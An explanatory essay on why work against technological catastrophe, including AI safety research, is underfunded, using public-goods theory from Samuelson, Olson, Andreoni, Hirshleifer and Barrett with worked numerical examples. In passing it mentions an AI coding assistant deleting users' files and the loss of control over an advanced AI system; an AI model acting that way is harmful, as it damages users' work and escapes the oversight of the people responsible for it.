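# Why preventing technological catastrophe is underfunded and often left to small groups

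## What makes safety work a public good

A technological catastrophe is a continental or global disaster that people cause with their own inventions. Examples include a nuclear war, the release of an engineered virus, and the loss of control over an advanced AI system. Safety work is anything that makes such a disaster less likely, including research into how AI systems fail, inspections of biological laboratories, tests that a company runs before releasing a product, and arms-control treaties. This work takes money and skilled people's time. Whoever pays for it usually gets only a small part of the benefit, because most of the people it protects live elsewhere or have never heard of it. Economists have written about such goods since the nineteenth century, and their standard prediction is that voluntary payment will produce too little of them.

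### The basic terms

Economists define a public good by two tests. In 1954, Paul Samuelson described a good of which each person's use leads to "no subtractions from any other individual's consumption of that good". A few years later, Richard Musgrave added the second test, that nobody can practically exclude people who have not paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces this history and gives national defence as the typical case. The definition does not depend on who produces the good, so a private foundation can produce a public good and a government can sell a private one, such as electricity.

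A lower chance of an engineered pandemic passes both tests. The protection that a person in Lima enjoys leaves no less for a person in Oslo, and there is no way to withhold it from Oslo if Oslo refuses to contribute. Goods that fail one test or both have names of their own:

| Kind of good | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can anyone shut out non-payers? | Safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
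| Private good | Yes | Yes | An hour of a security engineer's time |
| Club good | No | Yes | A database of accidents that only paying members of an industry body can read |
| Common resource | Yes | No | The public's patience with an industry, which each accident uses up |
| Public good | No | No | A lower chance of an engineered pandemic |

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that causes it. A laboratory that saves money on air filters creates a negative externality by putting the neighbouring town at risk. If it instead installs better filters than its own staff need, it creates a positive one. Every public good creates positive externalities, but some positive externalities come from things that are not public goods. For example, a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door, but only one farmer gains, so the beekeeper could in principle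 bargain with that farmer.

If a company pays for a method of detecting deception in AI systems and publishes it, the value that its competitors get from the method is called spillover. Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. A free rider need not be malicious, and may value the benefit highly enough to pay for it if that were the only way to get it.

### Ten companies and one project

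A hypothetical safety project would cost $50 million. Ten AI companies would each gain $20 million from avoided accidents and lawsuits (the private benefit), and the world as a whole, including those companies, would gain $1 billion (the social benefit). A company that paid for the project alone would lose $30 million, so none would fund it, and the world would miss out on a net gain of $950 million.

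Any three of the companies could agree to split the cost, paying about $16.7 million each and each coming out about $3.3 million ahead. The other seven would then each get $20 million in benefits without paying anything. So each company wants the others to make the deal without it, and has a reason to understate what the project is worth to it.

Even perfect cooperation among the ten would solve only part of the problem. Together they gain $200 million, while the other $800 million of benefit goes to people outside the group. They would therefore turn down a project that costs $300 million, even though it too is worth $1 billion to the world.

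The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which two people, Bob and Sally, each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150 to build. If they split the cost, each ends up 25 ahead. If only Bob contributes, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. If neither contributes, both get nothing. Bob does better by keeping his money whether Sally contributes (he gains 100 instead of 25) or not (he gets 0 instead of losing 50), and the same is true for Sally. They end up with no station, though both would have preferred to share the cost. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

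### How much is enough

Most safety work can be done in larger or smaller amounts. Under Samuelson's rule, the right amount is the one at which the marginal benefits, summed over everyone, equal the marginal cost.

MB₁(Q) + MB₂(Q) + … + MBₙ(Q) = MC(Q)

Q is the amount of safety work, each MB is what one more unit is worth to one person, and MC is what that unit costs. The MBs are added together because of the first test. A unit of protection serves everybody at once, so its value to each person counts, whereas a loaf of bread feeds one buyer and only has to be worth its price to that buyer. Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, notes that Erik Lindahl and Howard Bowen both saw this before Samuelson.

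Suppose, for example, that safety research comes in blocks that cost $10 million each. The first block is worth $12 million to each of the ten companies, the second $6 million, the third $3 million, the fourth $1.5 million and the fifth $750,000. A company thinking only of itself buys one block. To the ten companies together, the blocks are worth $120 million, $60 million, $30 million, $15 million and $7.5 million, so the group should buy four, and more if it counts the benefit to the public. A company can therefore spend a lot on safety for its own reasons and still leave most of the worthwhile work undone.

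The rule is hard to apply, partly because the right amount can depend on who is rich. Bergstrom gives the example of a couple, Claude and Dorothy, who divide their income between private spending and a shared good that Claude cares about more. In his equations, the efficient amount of the shared good is half the couple's income if all the private spending goes to Dorothy, three-fifths if they split it equally, and two-thirds if it all goes to Claude. Summing willingness to pay across the world gives more weight to the fears of rich countries because they can pay more. An earlier paper, *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* (Bergstrom 1993), also limits the rule to taxes that do not distort people's choices, and most real taxes do. Marginal benefits also can't be observed in a market, since a slightly safer world has no price and people have reasons to misreport what they would pay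 for one. These difficulties make the right amount uncertain, but they give the companies in the example no reason to count benefits that go to others.

### Who gains from which safety work

The share of the benefit that goes to whoever pays for safety work varies greatly with the kind of work. Making a product reliable mostly benefits its maker, because customers who buy an AI coding assistant do not want it to delete files and will switch to another if it does. Protecting an AI model from theft benefits both the company, by guarding its trade secrets, and the public, by keeping the model away from criminals. A published method for preventing a catastrophe may give the developer that paid for it a head start and some prestige, but most of the protection goes to people who paid nothing.

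A second division cuts across this one. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) separates safety work that is independent of the power of AI systems from work that is bound up with it. The first group includes testing protocols, plans for responding to incidents and shutdown mechanisms. The second includes alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), improvements in reliability, and methods for supervising AI systems as they grow more capable. The paper raises the concern that sharing this second kind of work may also spread dangerous capabilities. The division also matters for funding, because work that makes a system both safer and more useful brings in revenue, so one would expect companies to pay for much of it unprompted. Work that does not improve the product should be the most neglected.

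People tend to lump three different things together as "AI safety". The inputs, such as computing power, money and specialised staff, are ordinary private goods, because a researcher who works for one company is not working for another. The findings are closer to a club good, at least for a while. A company can keep a technique secret or patent it, although Blomquist and colleagues expect such knowledge to reach the rest of the field eventually, partly because AI safety researchers have usually published openly. The outcome, a lower risk of catastrophe, benefits everyone even when findings are kept secret, though secrecy makes the reduction in risk smaller. If one company hoards a technique, the world still benefits from that company being safer, but loses the safety the technique would have added at other companies.

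A public good can sometimes be funded by tying it to something its users can be charged for. Dues that ship owners paid in port often funded British lighthouses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts from Ronald Coase's history of them. John Stuart Mill had thought that no one would build lighthouses out of personal interest, since nobody could charge passing ships for the light, but ships could be charged for using the harbour. A safety levy on computing power would be a rough equivalent for AI, since developers cannot work without computing power.

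### How the idea reached the study of existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument into this field. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom gives several reasons why such risks are unusually hard to manage, including that reducing them is a global public good, which the market may therefore undersupply. He cites economists for this point and adds that action may have to be international because everyone is threatened, but he says little else about it. His inference from textbook theory was reasonable, but he offered no evidence of what people were actually spending.

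The next item on his list makes the problem much larger. Counting the welfare of future generations multiplies the harm of an existential catastrophe, by a factor that depends on how heavily one discounts benefits far in the future. Under Samuelson's rule, people who are not yet born belong in the sum of those who gain, but they cannot pay, vote or bargain. So even a world government that served every living person perfectly and had no free riders would do too little safety work if it consulted only the living. How much this matters depends on the moral question of whether it is a loss if future people never come to exist, and many thoughtful people think it is not. The case for undersupply holds even without counting future people, because everyone who gains in the example of the ten companies is already alive.

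Blomquist and colleagues apply the argument to AI. A company bears the whole cost of its safety measures but gets only part of the benefit, so it invests less than would be best for everyone. They see the same pattern among states, which hesitate to spend on safety when a rival may be spending on military or economic advantage instead. Their case is conceptual and relies on comparisons with climate, public health and nuclear safety.

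People use the phrase "public good" loosely. A statement by scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 applies it to safety protocols and methods of verification, while the Manhattan Declaration, issued the same month by another group of experts, applies it to scientific understanding of AI. A United Nations advisory body has a longer list. Lower risk itself fits the definition best, because no one can withhold it from others, as a determined owner can with protocols and knowledge.

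Much of the paper discusses reservations about calling safety a public good. Calling it everyone's responsibility may let the few companies and states that build the most powerful systems avoid their share. Companies that expect to have to share their safety advances may also invest less in making them, in which case the label would worsen the shortage of safety work. This seems the most serious worry, and patents were invented to address it in other fields. Poorer countries may see safety requirements as an obstacle to their development, much as they saw limits on emissions. Another problem is "safety-washing", in which a developer describes an advance in capability as an advance in safety. This also affects measurements of safety spending, since any total depends on who decides what counts.

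### Is it a tragedy of the commons?

Strictly speaking, the underfunding of safety work is a public goods problem, though people often call it a tragedy of the commons. A tragedy of the commons is the overuse of a shared resource such as a fish stock, where nobody can keep the boats out and each catch leaves fewer fish for the rest. The remedy is to limit access, through quotas or an owner who charges for entry. A public good, by contrast, is not used up. Too few people contribute to it, so the remedy is to find someone to pay for it.

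Risk-taking can also be seen as a commons problem. If the world can bear only so much danger in total, each reckless product launch uses up some of that allowance, much as each catch depletes a shared fishery. Both descriptions can be right, because the commons describes taking risks and the public good describes the work of reducing them. More funding for safety research would therefore not by itself stop anyone from behaving recklessly, nor would a limit on recklessness fund the research.

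It is also harder to agree on penalties for risky technology than for overfishing. Fishermen in a failing fishery can usually agree that the catch is shrinking, but people disagree about which technological catastrophes are possible at all, and it is hard to get a majority to punish conduct that many people consider harmless.

### Three claims to test

The argument so far is a deduction from assumptions about what people want and what they can capture. It implies that societies supply less protection against technological catastrophe than its value to them would justify, that a few people and organisations supply most of it, and that free riding is the reason. The last claim could be false even if the first two are true. In 2002, Bostrom explained the lack of systematic work by pointing to technologies that people had only recently begun to understand, a speculative subject that crossed several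 disciplines, and a dislike of thinking about depressing things. He did not mention free riding. If he was right, money should arrive once people take a danger seriously, whereas if free riding is the main cause, many of them will take it seriously and still wait for someone else to pay.

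## Theory of voluntary funding: who contributes and how much

How long people wait for someone else to pay, and who gives in first, depends mostly on how much each of them stands to gain. The American economist Mancur Olson built a theory of groups on this observation. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that in a large group of rational, self-interested people, each will leave the work to the others, even when all of them agree on what they want and how to get it. Many social scientists of his day had assumed that people with a common interest would act on it together, much as one person acts on a personal interest. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The name overstates his claim, since he allowed for groups in which somebody pays.

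His best evidence is taxation. No major state in modern history has managed to fund itself through voluntary payments, even though states can draw on patriotism, a shared culture and the obvious usefulness of law and order. This shows that people would give far too little to run a state, not that they would give nothing.

### Olson on small and large groups

Olson gave a test for whether any member of a group will pay for a shared benefit alone. Let V be the benefit's value to the whole group, C its cost, and F the fraction of V that goes to one member. That member gains from paying the full cost if F × V is greater than C, or equivalently if F is greater than C/V. In the earlier example of ten AI companies, a $50 million project was worth $200 million to the group, so C/V was 25 per cent. Each company got 10 per cent of the benefit, so none would pay alone. If one company were much larger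 and got 30 per cent, it would pay the $50 million and receive $60 million in benefits, and the other nine would receive $140 million in benefits without paying.

Olson called a group "privileged" if it has such a member. In an "intermediate" group, nobody gains enough to pay alone, but the group is small enough that members notice whether the others contribute. The ten equal companies are like this, and Olson thought it indeterminate whether such a group would reach a deal. In a "latent" group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to any other member, so nobody reacts when it is missing and nobody has a reason to contribute. Most people whom a global catastrophe would harm are in this position.

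A larger group is less able to fund a shared good because each member gets a smaller fraction of the benefit, more members are needed to form a coalition that would gain by paying, and finding them and bargaining with them costs more. David Hume made a similar point in the eighteenth century, in a passage that Olson quotes. Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each knows the project will fail without him, but a thousand people cannot because each looks for an excuse to leave the expense to the rest.

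Inequality among members can matter more than their number. A group of a thousand with one very large member may do better than a group of ten equals. Olson expected unequal groups to supply themselves with more of a shared benefit, though he also expected what he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The largest member buys as much as it wants for itself, which is already more than the smaller ones would have bought, so they add nothing. It could threaten to cut back unless they help, but carrying out the threat would hurt it more than them, so they have little reason to believe it. Olson suggested that this might explain why large countries seem to pay a disproportionate share of the costs of NATO and the United Nations. He conceded in a footnote that the real outcome is usually less extreme. A member that pays heavily becomes poorer and values its remaining money more, while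 those who paid nothing have money to spare and may spend some of it on the common cause.

### One enthusiast among a hundred

An example shows how large the shortfall can be. A hundred people benefit from safety work that costs $1 per unit. Each of them values a total of G units at v × √G dollars, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The value of v is 2 for 99 of them and 10 for one enthusiast.

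An extra unit is worth v/(2√G) to each person. The enthusiast goes on buying until this falls to $1:

10/(2√G) = 1, so √G = 5 and G = 25

Any of the others, if alone, would stop at G = 1. Once the enthusiast has supplied 25 units, one more is worth only 20 cents to each of them, so they pay nothing. Samuelson's rule, by contrast, adds up everyone's marginal benefit. The values of v sum to 99 × 2 + 10 = 208, which gives

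208/(2√G) = 1, so √G = 104 and G = 10,816

The enthusiast therefore supplies less than 0.25 per cent of the efficient amount. The welfare loss is proportionally somewhat smaller than the shortfall in supply, because the first units do the most good. The 25 units give the group a net gain of $1,015, about 9 per cent of the maximum possible gain of $10,816.

Everyone in this example understands the situation. If all hundred members split the cost of the efficient amount equally, each would pay about $108, and an ordinary member would come out about $100 ahead instead of $10. But a member who dropped out of that arrangement would save the $108 and lose only about $1 worth of protection. If the enthusiast left, the free riders would together supply at most one unit.

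Now suppose a government taxes the 99 about ten cents each and buys 10 units. The enthusiast still wants a total of 25, so he cuts his own purchases to 15, and the group has exactly as much protection as before. Economists call this crowding out. The tax only moves $10 from the 99 to the enthusiast. To raise the total, the government would have to supply more than 25 units by itself, and the enthusiast would then give nothing.

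One person supplies far too little under any reasonable choice of formula for value, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the formula. If value rises with G to some power a, the efficient amount exceeds the voluntary one by a factor of 20.8 (that is, 208/10) raised to the power 1/(1 − a). With the square root, the factor is about 433. If a is one quarter it is about 57, and if a is three quarters it is about 187,000. If value instead follows the natural logarithm of 1 + G, the enthusiast buys 9 units and the efficient amount is 207, which is 23 times as much.

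The complete crowding out is more fragile, because it also depends on the example's assumption that the enthusiast's wish for protection is unrelated to his wealth. In a model where richer people want more protection, crowding out is not complete.

### When each donor watches the others

The standard model of voluntary funding comes from *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986). Each person divides their income between private spending and a gift to a common pot, taking everyone else's gifts as given. Choosing a gift therefore amounts to choosing the pot's total, which cannot be less than what the others give because nobody can withdraw others' gifts. The paper shows that under weak assumptions there is exactly one equilibrium, a set of gifts at which nobody wants to change their own.

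A simple version has two donors, each of whom keeps giving until the common pot is as large as his own remaining private budget. If their incomes are 70 and 50, they give 30 and 10, so the pot holds 40 and each has 40 left. If 10 of income is moved from the richer to the poorer, both have 60 and give 20, and the pot still holds 40. Each donor's gift changes by exactly as much as his income. This neutrality result made the model famous. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, prove it without relying on the form of people's preferences. The contributors' conditions for being content with the total add up to a single equation in which their incomes appear only as a combined sum, so the total does not depend on how that income is divided among them.

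The result fails once a transfer changes who gives. With incomes of 90 and 30, the richer donor gives 45, and the poorer one stops giving because that amount already exceeds his whole income. The total is larger than before, which fits Olson's view of unequal groups, but still short of the efficient amount, 60.

Crowding out follows the same logic. Take a lone contributor with an income of 50, who gives 25 and keeps 25. If the government taxes him 10 and adds it to the pot, he gives 15 and the total stays at 25. If it raises the 10 from people who were giving nothing, he gives 20 and the total rises to 30, because the outside money makes him better off and he keeps only part of the gain for himself. So the theory predicts dollar-for-dollar crowding out when the tax falls on donors and is smaller than their gifts, and only partial crowding out when it falls on people who give nothing. Most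 taxpayers give nothing to prevent technological catastrophes, so partial crowding out is the more relevant case. Barbieri and Malueg find that when people have private information, the reduction in giving can be less than, equal to or greater than one for one, so a general rule is even harder to defend.

Donors may also give to more than one cause. Faias and colleagues describe a chain in which one donor gives only to cause A, a second gives to both A and B, and a third gives only to B. If income moves from the first donor to the third, the second shifts money from B to A, and both causes receive the same amount as before. A government that starts funding one kind of safety work might therefore indirectly fund another. Its funding would crowd out private donations to the first kind, but it would not be wasted if the second kind needed the money more.

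### Why the share of donors shrinks

Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, found that in this model the fraction of people who contribute falls to zero as the population grows. In equilibrium, people with incomes below some cut-off give nothing. If more people with the same range of incomes join, those above the cut-off would at first add their gifts. The total would then be larger than the existing donors want, so all of them would give less, and those nearest the cut-off would stop. As the population keeps growing, the cut-off rises until only people with incomes close to the top of the range still give.

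As a rough application of the two-donor rule, suppose incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each person is willing to give until the pot equals the money he has left. The cut-off income, below which people give nothing, then equals the size of the pot.

| Population | Total in the pot | Share of people who give | Efficient total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87 | 13% | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 4.4% | 25,000 |
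| 1,000,000 | 99.9 | 0.14% | 25,000,000 |

When the number of beneficiaries grows ten-thousandfold, the number of donors rises from 13 to about 1,400, but total protection increases by only about 15 per cent. The amount worth supplying, by contrast, grows with the population.

Andreoni presented this result as a reason to reject the model, so it should not be read as a forecast that a handful of rich people will pay for preventing catastrophes. The model wrongly predicts that almost nobody gives to the Red Cross. National surveys at the time found that more than 85 per cent of American households gave to charity, and even the poorest quarter gave about $70 a year on average in 1971. Bernheim (1986) had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument, that assuming people care about their own gifts only for the sake of the total has "untenable implications".

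Concentrated funding is weaker evidence of free riding than it looks. If a few people pay for nearly all the work against some danger, the rest may be free riding, or they may not believe in the danger. In the worked case, a person with v = 2 and a person with v = 0 both give nothing as long as the enthusiast is paying, so we can't tell them apart by counting donors.

### Warm glow

Andreoni's own solution was to assume that people also enjoy giving. In *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (1990), he called this "warm glow", a term that also covers relief from guilt and social pressure. Someone else's gift can protect a donor from a pandemic as well as his own can, but it doesn't give him the warm glow. The two gifts are therefore not perfect substitutes, so when others give more, he reduces his own gift by less than the amount they add.

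In the worked case, suppose that giving g dollars is worth an additional 2√g to the enthusiast. He now supplies 36 units instead of 25. If the government adds 10, he cuts back by 8 instead of 10, and the total rises to 38. If the other 99 people feel the same glow, each of them gives about $1.20, the enthusiast gives about $3.30, and the total comes to about 123. When the government then adds 10, the total rises by roughly 9. Everyone gives, and government funding crowds out little private giving, which is much closer to how ordinary charities work.

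But the total of 123 is still barely over 1 per cent of 10,816. Warm glow explains why many people give something, but it does much less to bring giving near the efficient level. It comes from the act of giving, and the theory doesn't make it proportional to the good a gift does. A cause with photographs of the people it has helped may produce more warm glow than a cause that succeeds when nothing happens. If so, funding for work against unprecedented disasters could remain close to the bleak version of the model even while charity in general does not. This is a conjecture about psychology, and the theory doesn't establish it.

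### When one volunteer is enough

In all of these models, more money buys more protection, but sometimes a single act is enough to protect everyone. Suppose that ten laboratories use the same faulty containment equipment. Any of them could protect all ten by reporting the fault, but the one that did so would face an embarrassing investigation. Diekmann (1985) analysed games of this kind in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each player would rather that someone else acted, but would rather act than see nobody do so. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, no choice is best regardless of what the others do.

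Let the benefit to each player be b and the cost of acting be c, with c smaller than b. There are equilibria in which one particular player acts and the rest do not, but players who are alike and cannot talk have no way to decide who it should be. The remaining possibility is that each acts with some probability. Call the probability that a given player does nothing q. A player who acts gets b − c for certain. One who does nothing gets b unless all of the other N − 1 players do nothing as well, so he can expect b(1 − qᴺ⁻¹). He will be willing to leave it to chance only if the two are equal:

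b − c = b(1 − qᴺ⁻¹), so qᴺ⁻¹ = c/b and q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The chance that nobody acts is qᴺ, which equals (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). If the cost is one fifth of the benefit, the results are as follows.

| Players | Chance that a given player acts | Chance that nobody acts | Chance that two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 64% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 51% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% | 48% |

As the group grows, each player becomes so much less likely to act that the chance of nobody acting rises. It approaches but never exceeds c/b, which is 20 per cent if b is 5 and c is 1. *Let George Do It*, a paper on the same game, points out that one person's costly action is enough however many people benefit, so a bigger group ought to get protection at a lower cost per head. This equilibrium wastes that opportunity, because each player expects only b − c, the same as he would get by always acting himself.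 With these values he expects 4, whereas ten players who drew lots to decide who acts would each expect 4.9.

By Olson's definition, all these groups are privileged, since every member would gain by acting alone. He recognized that each might hold back in the mistaken belief that another would act, but thought it unlikely that they would all make this mistake forever. That is reasonable when the fault can wait and everyone can see that nobody has reported it, but not when the first failure is the catastrophe. The calculation assumes that players cannot communicate or take turns, and people in experiments volunteer more often than it predicts.

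### Two meanings of "small group"

The claim that small groups supply public goods can mean two different things. Olson meant groups with few beneficiaries, who can find one another and agree to pay, like Hume's two neighbours or the members of an industry. In Andreoni's result, a vast population benefits and the small group is the few people who still donate, like the enthusiast among the hundred.

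A small group of beneficiaries can in principle agree on the right amount for itself, but it ignores outsiders. An industry that grows from ten members to a thousand may lose its ability to organise altogether. A few contributors among many beneficiaries need no agreement with anyone, but they fall further short of the efficient amount as the number of beneficiaries grows. If the enthusiast has 999 neighbours instead of 99, he still supplies 25 units, but the efficient amount rises from 10,816 to just over a million.

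Olson noticed that one member of a very large group might pay for everybody, but dismissed the case in a footnote as "surely empirically trivial". It arises only when a benefit costs so little, compared with its value to one person, that he would buy it alone. Olson called it an empirical assumption, not a truth of logic, that the benefits large groups want cost more than this. The assumption may well fail for some protection against technological catastrophe, since a research group costs little compared with the fortunes of the richest people. It looks weaker still if the donor is an altruist. An enthusiast who cared about his 99 neighbours as much as about himself would want all 10,816 units, and only his budget would stop him. Olson's theory explains little about such people, and he said himself that it was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic groups.

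### Taxes, matching and conditional pledges

Taxation is the textbook remedy, because it makes free riding illegal. Olson showed that a perfect tax would make each person's share of the cost of another unit equal to his share of the benefit. In the worked case, the enthusiast would pay 10/208 of the bill, about $520, and each of the others would pay 2/208, or $104. At those prices, all hundred would independently ask for 10,816 units. But the government would have to know everyone's v, which people have a reason to understate so that they pay less. An equal tax of $108 a head would do nearly as well here, but only because 99 of the hundred are identical. For a global benefit, nobody can levy the tax, and countries have much the same incentive to free ride as the hundred people do.

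Organisations that cannot tax can use what Olson called selective incentives, which reward only those who contribute or penalise only those who don't. A trade association might offer cheap insurance to members who pay for its safety research. This works if the association can exclude non-members from the insurance, and it raises only as much as people will pay for the insurance.

Matching keeps existing donors giving instead of displacing them. Suppose the government uses money from the other 99 people to add a dollar for each dollar the enthusiast gives. A unit now costs him 50 cents, so he keeps buying until another unit is worth only 50 cents to him, which happens at G = 100. He pays $50, and the other 99 pay $50 in total. A flat grant of the same $50 would have produced only 50 units, because he would have stopped giving. With the match, each of the 99 spends about 51 cents and gets $10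 of extra protection, and the enthusiast is better off too. To reach the efficient amount, the government would have to add almost $20 for every dollar he gives.

According to Faias and colleagues, Hal Varian showed in 1994 that two contributors can both gain by subsidising each other's gifts, and Liu found in 2019 that small matching grants benefit everyone if all consumers are contributors. But if donors fund the match through their own taxes and see the connection, in the pure model the subsidy can be as neutral as a transfer of income. Andreoni thought this prediction implausible, and it was one of his reasons for adding warm glow to the model.

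A conditional pledge, or assurance contract, needs no government. Each of the ten companies promises $5 million towards the $50 million project, and the promise binds only if all ten sign. No company then risks paying for a project that fails for lack of funds, but a company that expects another to refuse has no reason to sign, so all ten may refuse. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract to solve this problem. If too few companies sign, the organiser pays a bonus to those that did. With a bonus of $1 million, a company that signs gains $15 million if the other nine also sign and $1 million if any of them refuses. A company that refuses gains nothing in either case. Signing is therefore better whatever the others do, and if all ten companies recognise this, the organiser pays no bonus.

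The scheme works because every company must sign. If the contract required only three companies, at about $16.7 million each, a company that expected three others to sign would do better by staying out. Olson had discussed a similar plan, a vote in which members pledge to contribute only if nearly all the others do. He objected that if the plan requires everyone, any single member can hold out for a bribe, and several may try. A take-it-or-leave-it offer solves this problem only if the companies believe the organiser will refuse to renegotiate. The organiser also needs to know roughly what the project is worth to each company. A company that values it at $4 million will refuse to pay $5 million, and the organiser will then owe the other nine a total of $9 million. No contract among the ten would fund the $300 million project from the earlier example, because it costs more than they would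 gain from it.

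## Theory of different kinds of protection: when one small group is enough

Most of the models so far add contributions together, so a dollar buys the same protection whoever spends it. This fits a research fund, but not a vaccine that one laboratory has to discover, or a disease that survives as long as a single country harbours it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that the shortfall in voluntary funding depends on how contributions combine. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods in a similar way and called the main types single best effort, weakest link and aggregate effort.

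### Maximum, minimum and sum

Let Q be the level of protection, and x₁ to xₙ what each of n contributors puts in.

Single best effort: Q = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Weakest link: Q = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Aggregate effort: Q = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the three rules with a walled city. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters. If it has one wall of uneven height, attackers will come over the lowest stretch. If everyone works on the same stretch, the builders' efforts add up. If five builders contribute 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 units of work, the city gets 10 units of protection in the first case, 1 in the second and 20 in the third.

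| Type | Protection from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 | If the largest contributor adds 5 | If the smallest adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Aggregate effort | 20 | 25 | 21 |

Five more units from the strongest builder do nothing for a weakest-link good, while a single unit from the weakest builder doubles it.

### Who pays under each rule

The two donors from the last section had incomes of 70 and 50, and each gave until the level of protection equalled the money he had left. If protection is the sum of their gifts, it reaches 40, against an efficient level of 60. If only the larger gift counts (single best effort), either the richer donor gives 35 and the poorer nothing, or the poorer gives 25 and the richer nothing, and each would prefer the other to pay. If only the smaller gift counts (weakest link), the poorer donor gives 25 and the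 richer matches him, because giving more would add no protection. The efficient level is then only 30, because each unit of protection requires a unit from both donors.

The shortfall is a third when gifts add up, a sixth under weakest link, and at least two fifths under single best effort. This agrees with Hirshleifer's general result that the weakest-link rule makes underfunding milder and the single-best-effort rule makes it worse. He thought it might also explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival can depend on each person doing their duty. Protection can still be poor when the shortfall is mild. The weakest-link donors spend 50 between them and get a level of only 25.

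A single best effort depends on whether anyone gains enough to pay for it alone. This is Olson's test, which Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) applies to countries. The two polio vaccines met it, since the March of Dimes, a private American organisation, funded the research on both for the benefit of Americans, and the whole world now uses them. Vaccines for tropical diseases do not meet it, because the countries that could afford the research have few patients. In such cases, a small group can be enough only if it is altruistic or if several countries share the cost.

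For a weakest-link good, each participant has a reason to match the others' effort but not to exceed it. In Varian's model, the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the highest level of effort that the group can sustain. Lower levels, down to zero, can also persist because nobody gains by being careful alone. If the participants are identical, the best of these levels is efficient, however many participants there are. If their costs differ, each newcomer makes the system less reliable on average, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody with a very high cost of care. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, find that when participants know only their own costs, even the best outcome is inefficient.

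A small group cannot supply a weakest-link good through its own precautions, but it can pay for others to take precautions. Smallpox was eradicated partly in this way. Rich countries had already eliminated the disease at home but were still vaccinating against its return, so they stood to save money if poor countries eliminated it too. Barrett puts outside help at about $100 million over roughly ten years, and the benefit to the world at about $1.35 billion a year. Even so, voluntary contributions were meagre, the poor countries bore two thirds of the cost of eliminating the disease within their borders, and the campaign nearly failed.

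When protection depends on aggregate effort, a small group can make a start, but it falls further short as the number of beneficiaries grows. Others may also undo part of its work. When some countries cut pollution, their industries' costs rise and some polluting production moves abroad. Blomquist and colleagues expect something similar in AI if developers move to places with lighter rules.

### Finding a safety method

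An essay by the research group AI Impacts (2016) applied Barrett's scheme to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It classed the technical problem of making such a system safe as a single best effort, like deflecting an asteroid. It classed the fair sharing of the benefits as "mutual restraint", in which countries provide the good by refraining from something. AI Impacts expected a substantial attempt at the technical problem if governments led the development of AI and did not race each other. Instead, competing companies have led it. A large country contains a noticeable fraction of the people whom a safety method would protect, so its own benefit might cover the cost, but a company's own benefit usually won't.

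Blomquist and colleagues also apply the three types to AI. They suggest that breakthroughs such as better formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) depend on the single best effort, that basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever people build or use AI depend on the weakest link, and that the joint development of safety standards depends on aggregate effort.

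One success is enough for a discovery, but it may take many attempts, because nobody knows in advance whose effort will be the best. If one team has a 10 per cent chance of finding a method, ten teams with independent chances have a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An eleventh team would add about 3.5 percentage points. If all ten teams pursue the same idea, they may be little more likely to succeed than one team.

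That makes it hard to know how far to concentrate the work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a joint international Safety Project that would give researchers exceptional computing power, engineers and access to AI models. The project would publish its safety findings. To give countries a reason to join, it could let member states jointly own its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. This is attractive if the main obstacle is a lack of equipment that no small group can afford, but several independent groups would probably do better if the obstacle is a lack of ideas.

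### From discovery to use

A published method protects nobody until developers use it, and using it may require more computing power, slow the product or delay its release. AI researchers often call these drawbacks the alignment tax. Suppose a method would save a developer $5 million a year in accidents and lawsuits, and spare everyone else $100 million a year in expected harm. If it costs $2 million a year, the developer will use it without prompting. If it costs $20 million, the developer won't use it, even though the world would be $85 million a year better off if it did. Research that makes a known method cheaper can therefore do more good than research that finds a better but more expensive one.

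How much harm one holdout does depends on the danger, though adoption is usually described as a weakest-link problem. For accidents, suppose each of ten developers has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster, and the method cuts this to 0.1 per cent. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 9.6 per cent if nobody uses the method, 1.9 per cent if nine do and 1.0 per cent if all ten do. Nine adopters get about 90 per cent of the possible reduction, so this is closer to an aggregate-effort problem. It is more like a weakest-link problem if the holdout is also careless in other ways. If its own risk is 5 per cent, the total is 5.9 per cent even with nine adopters.

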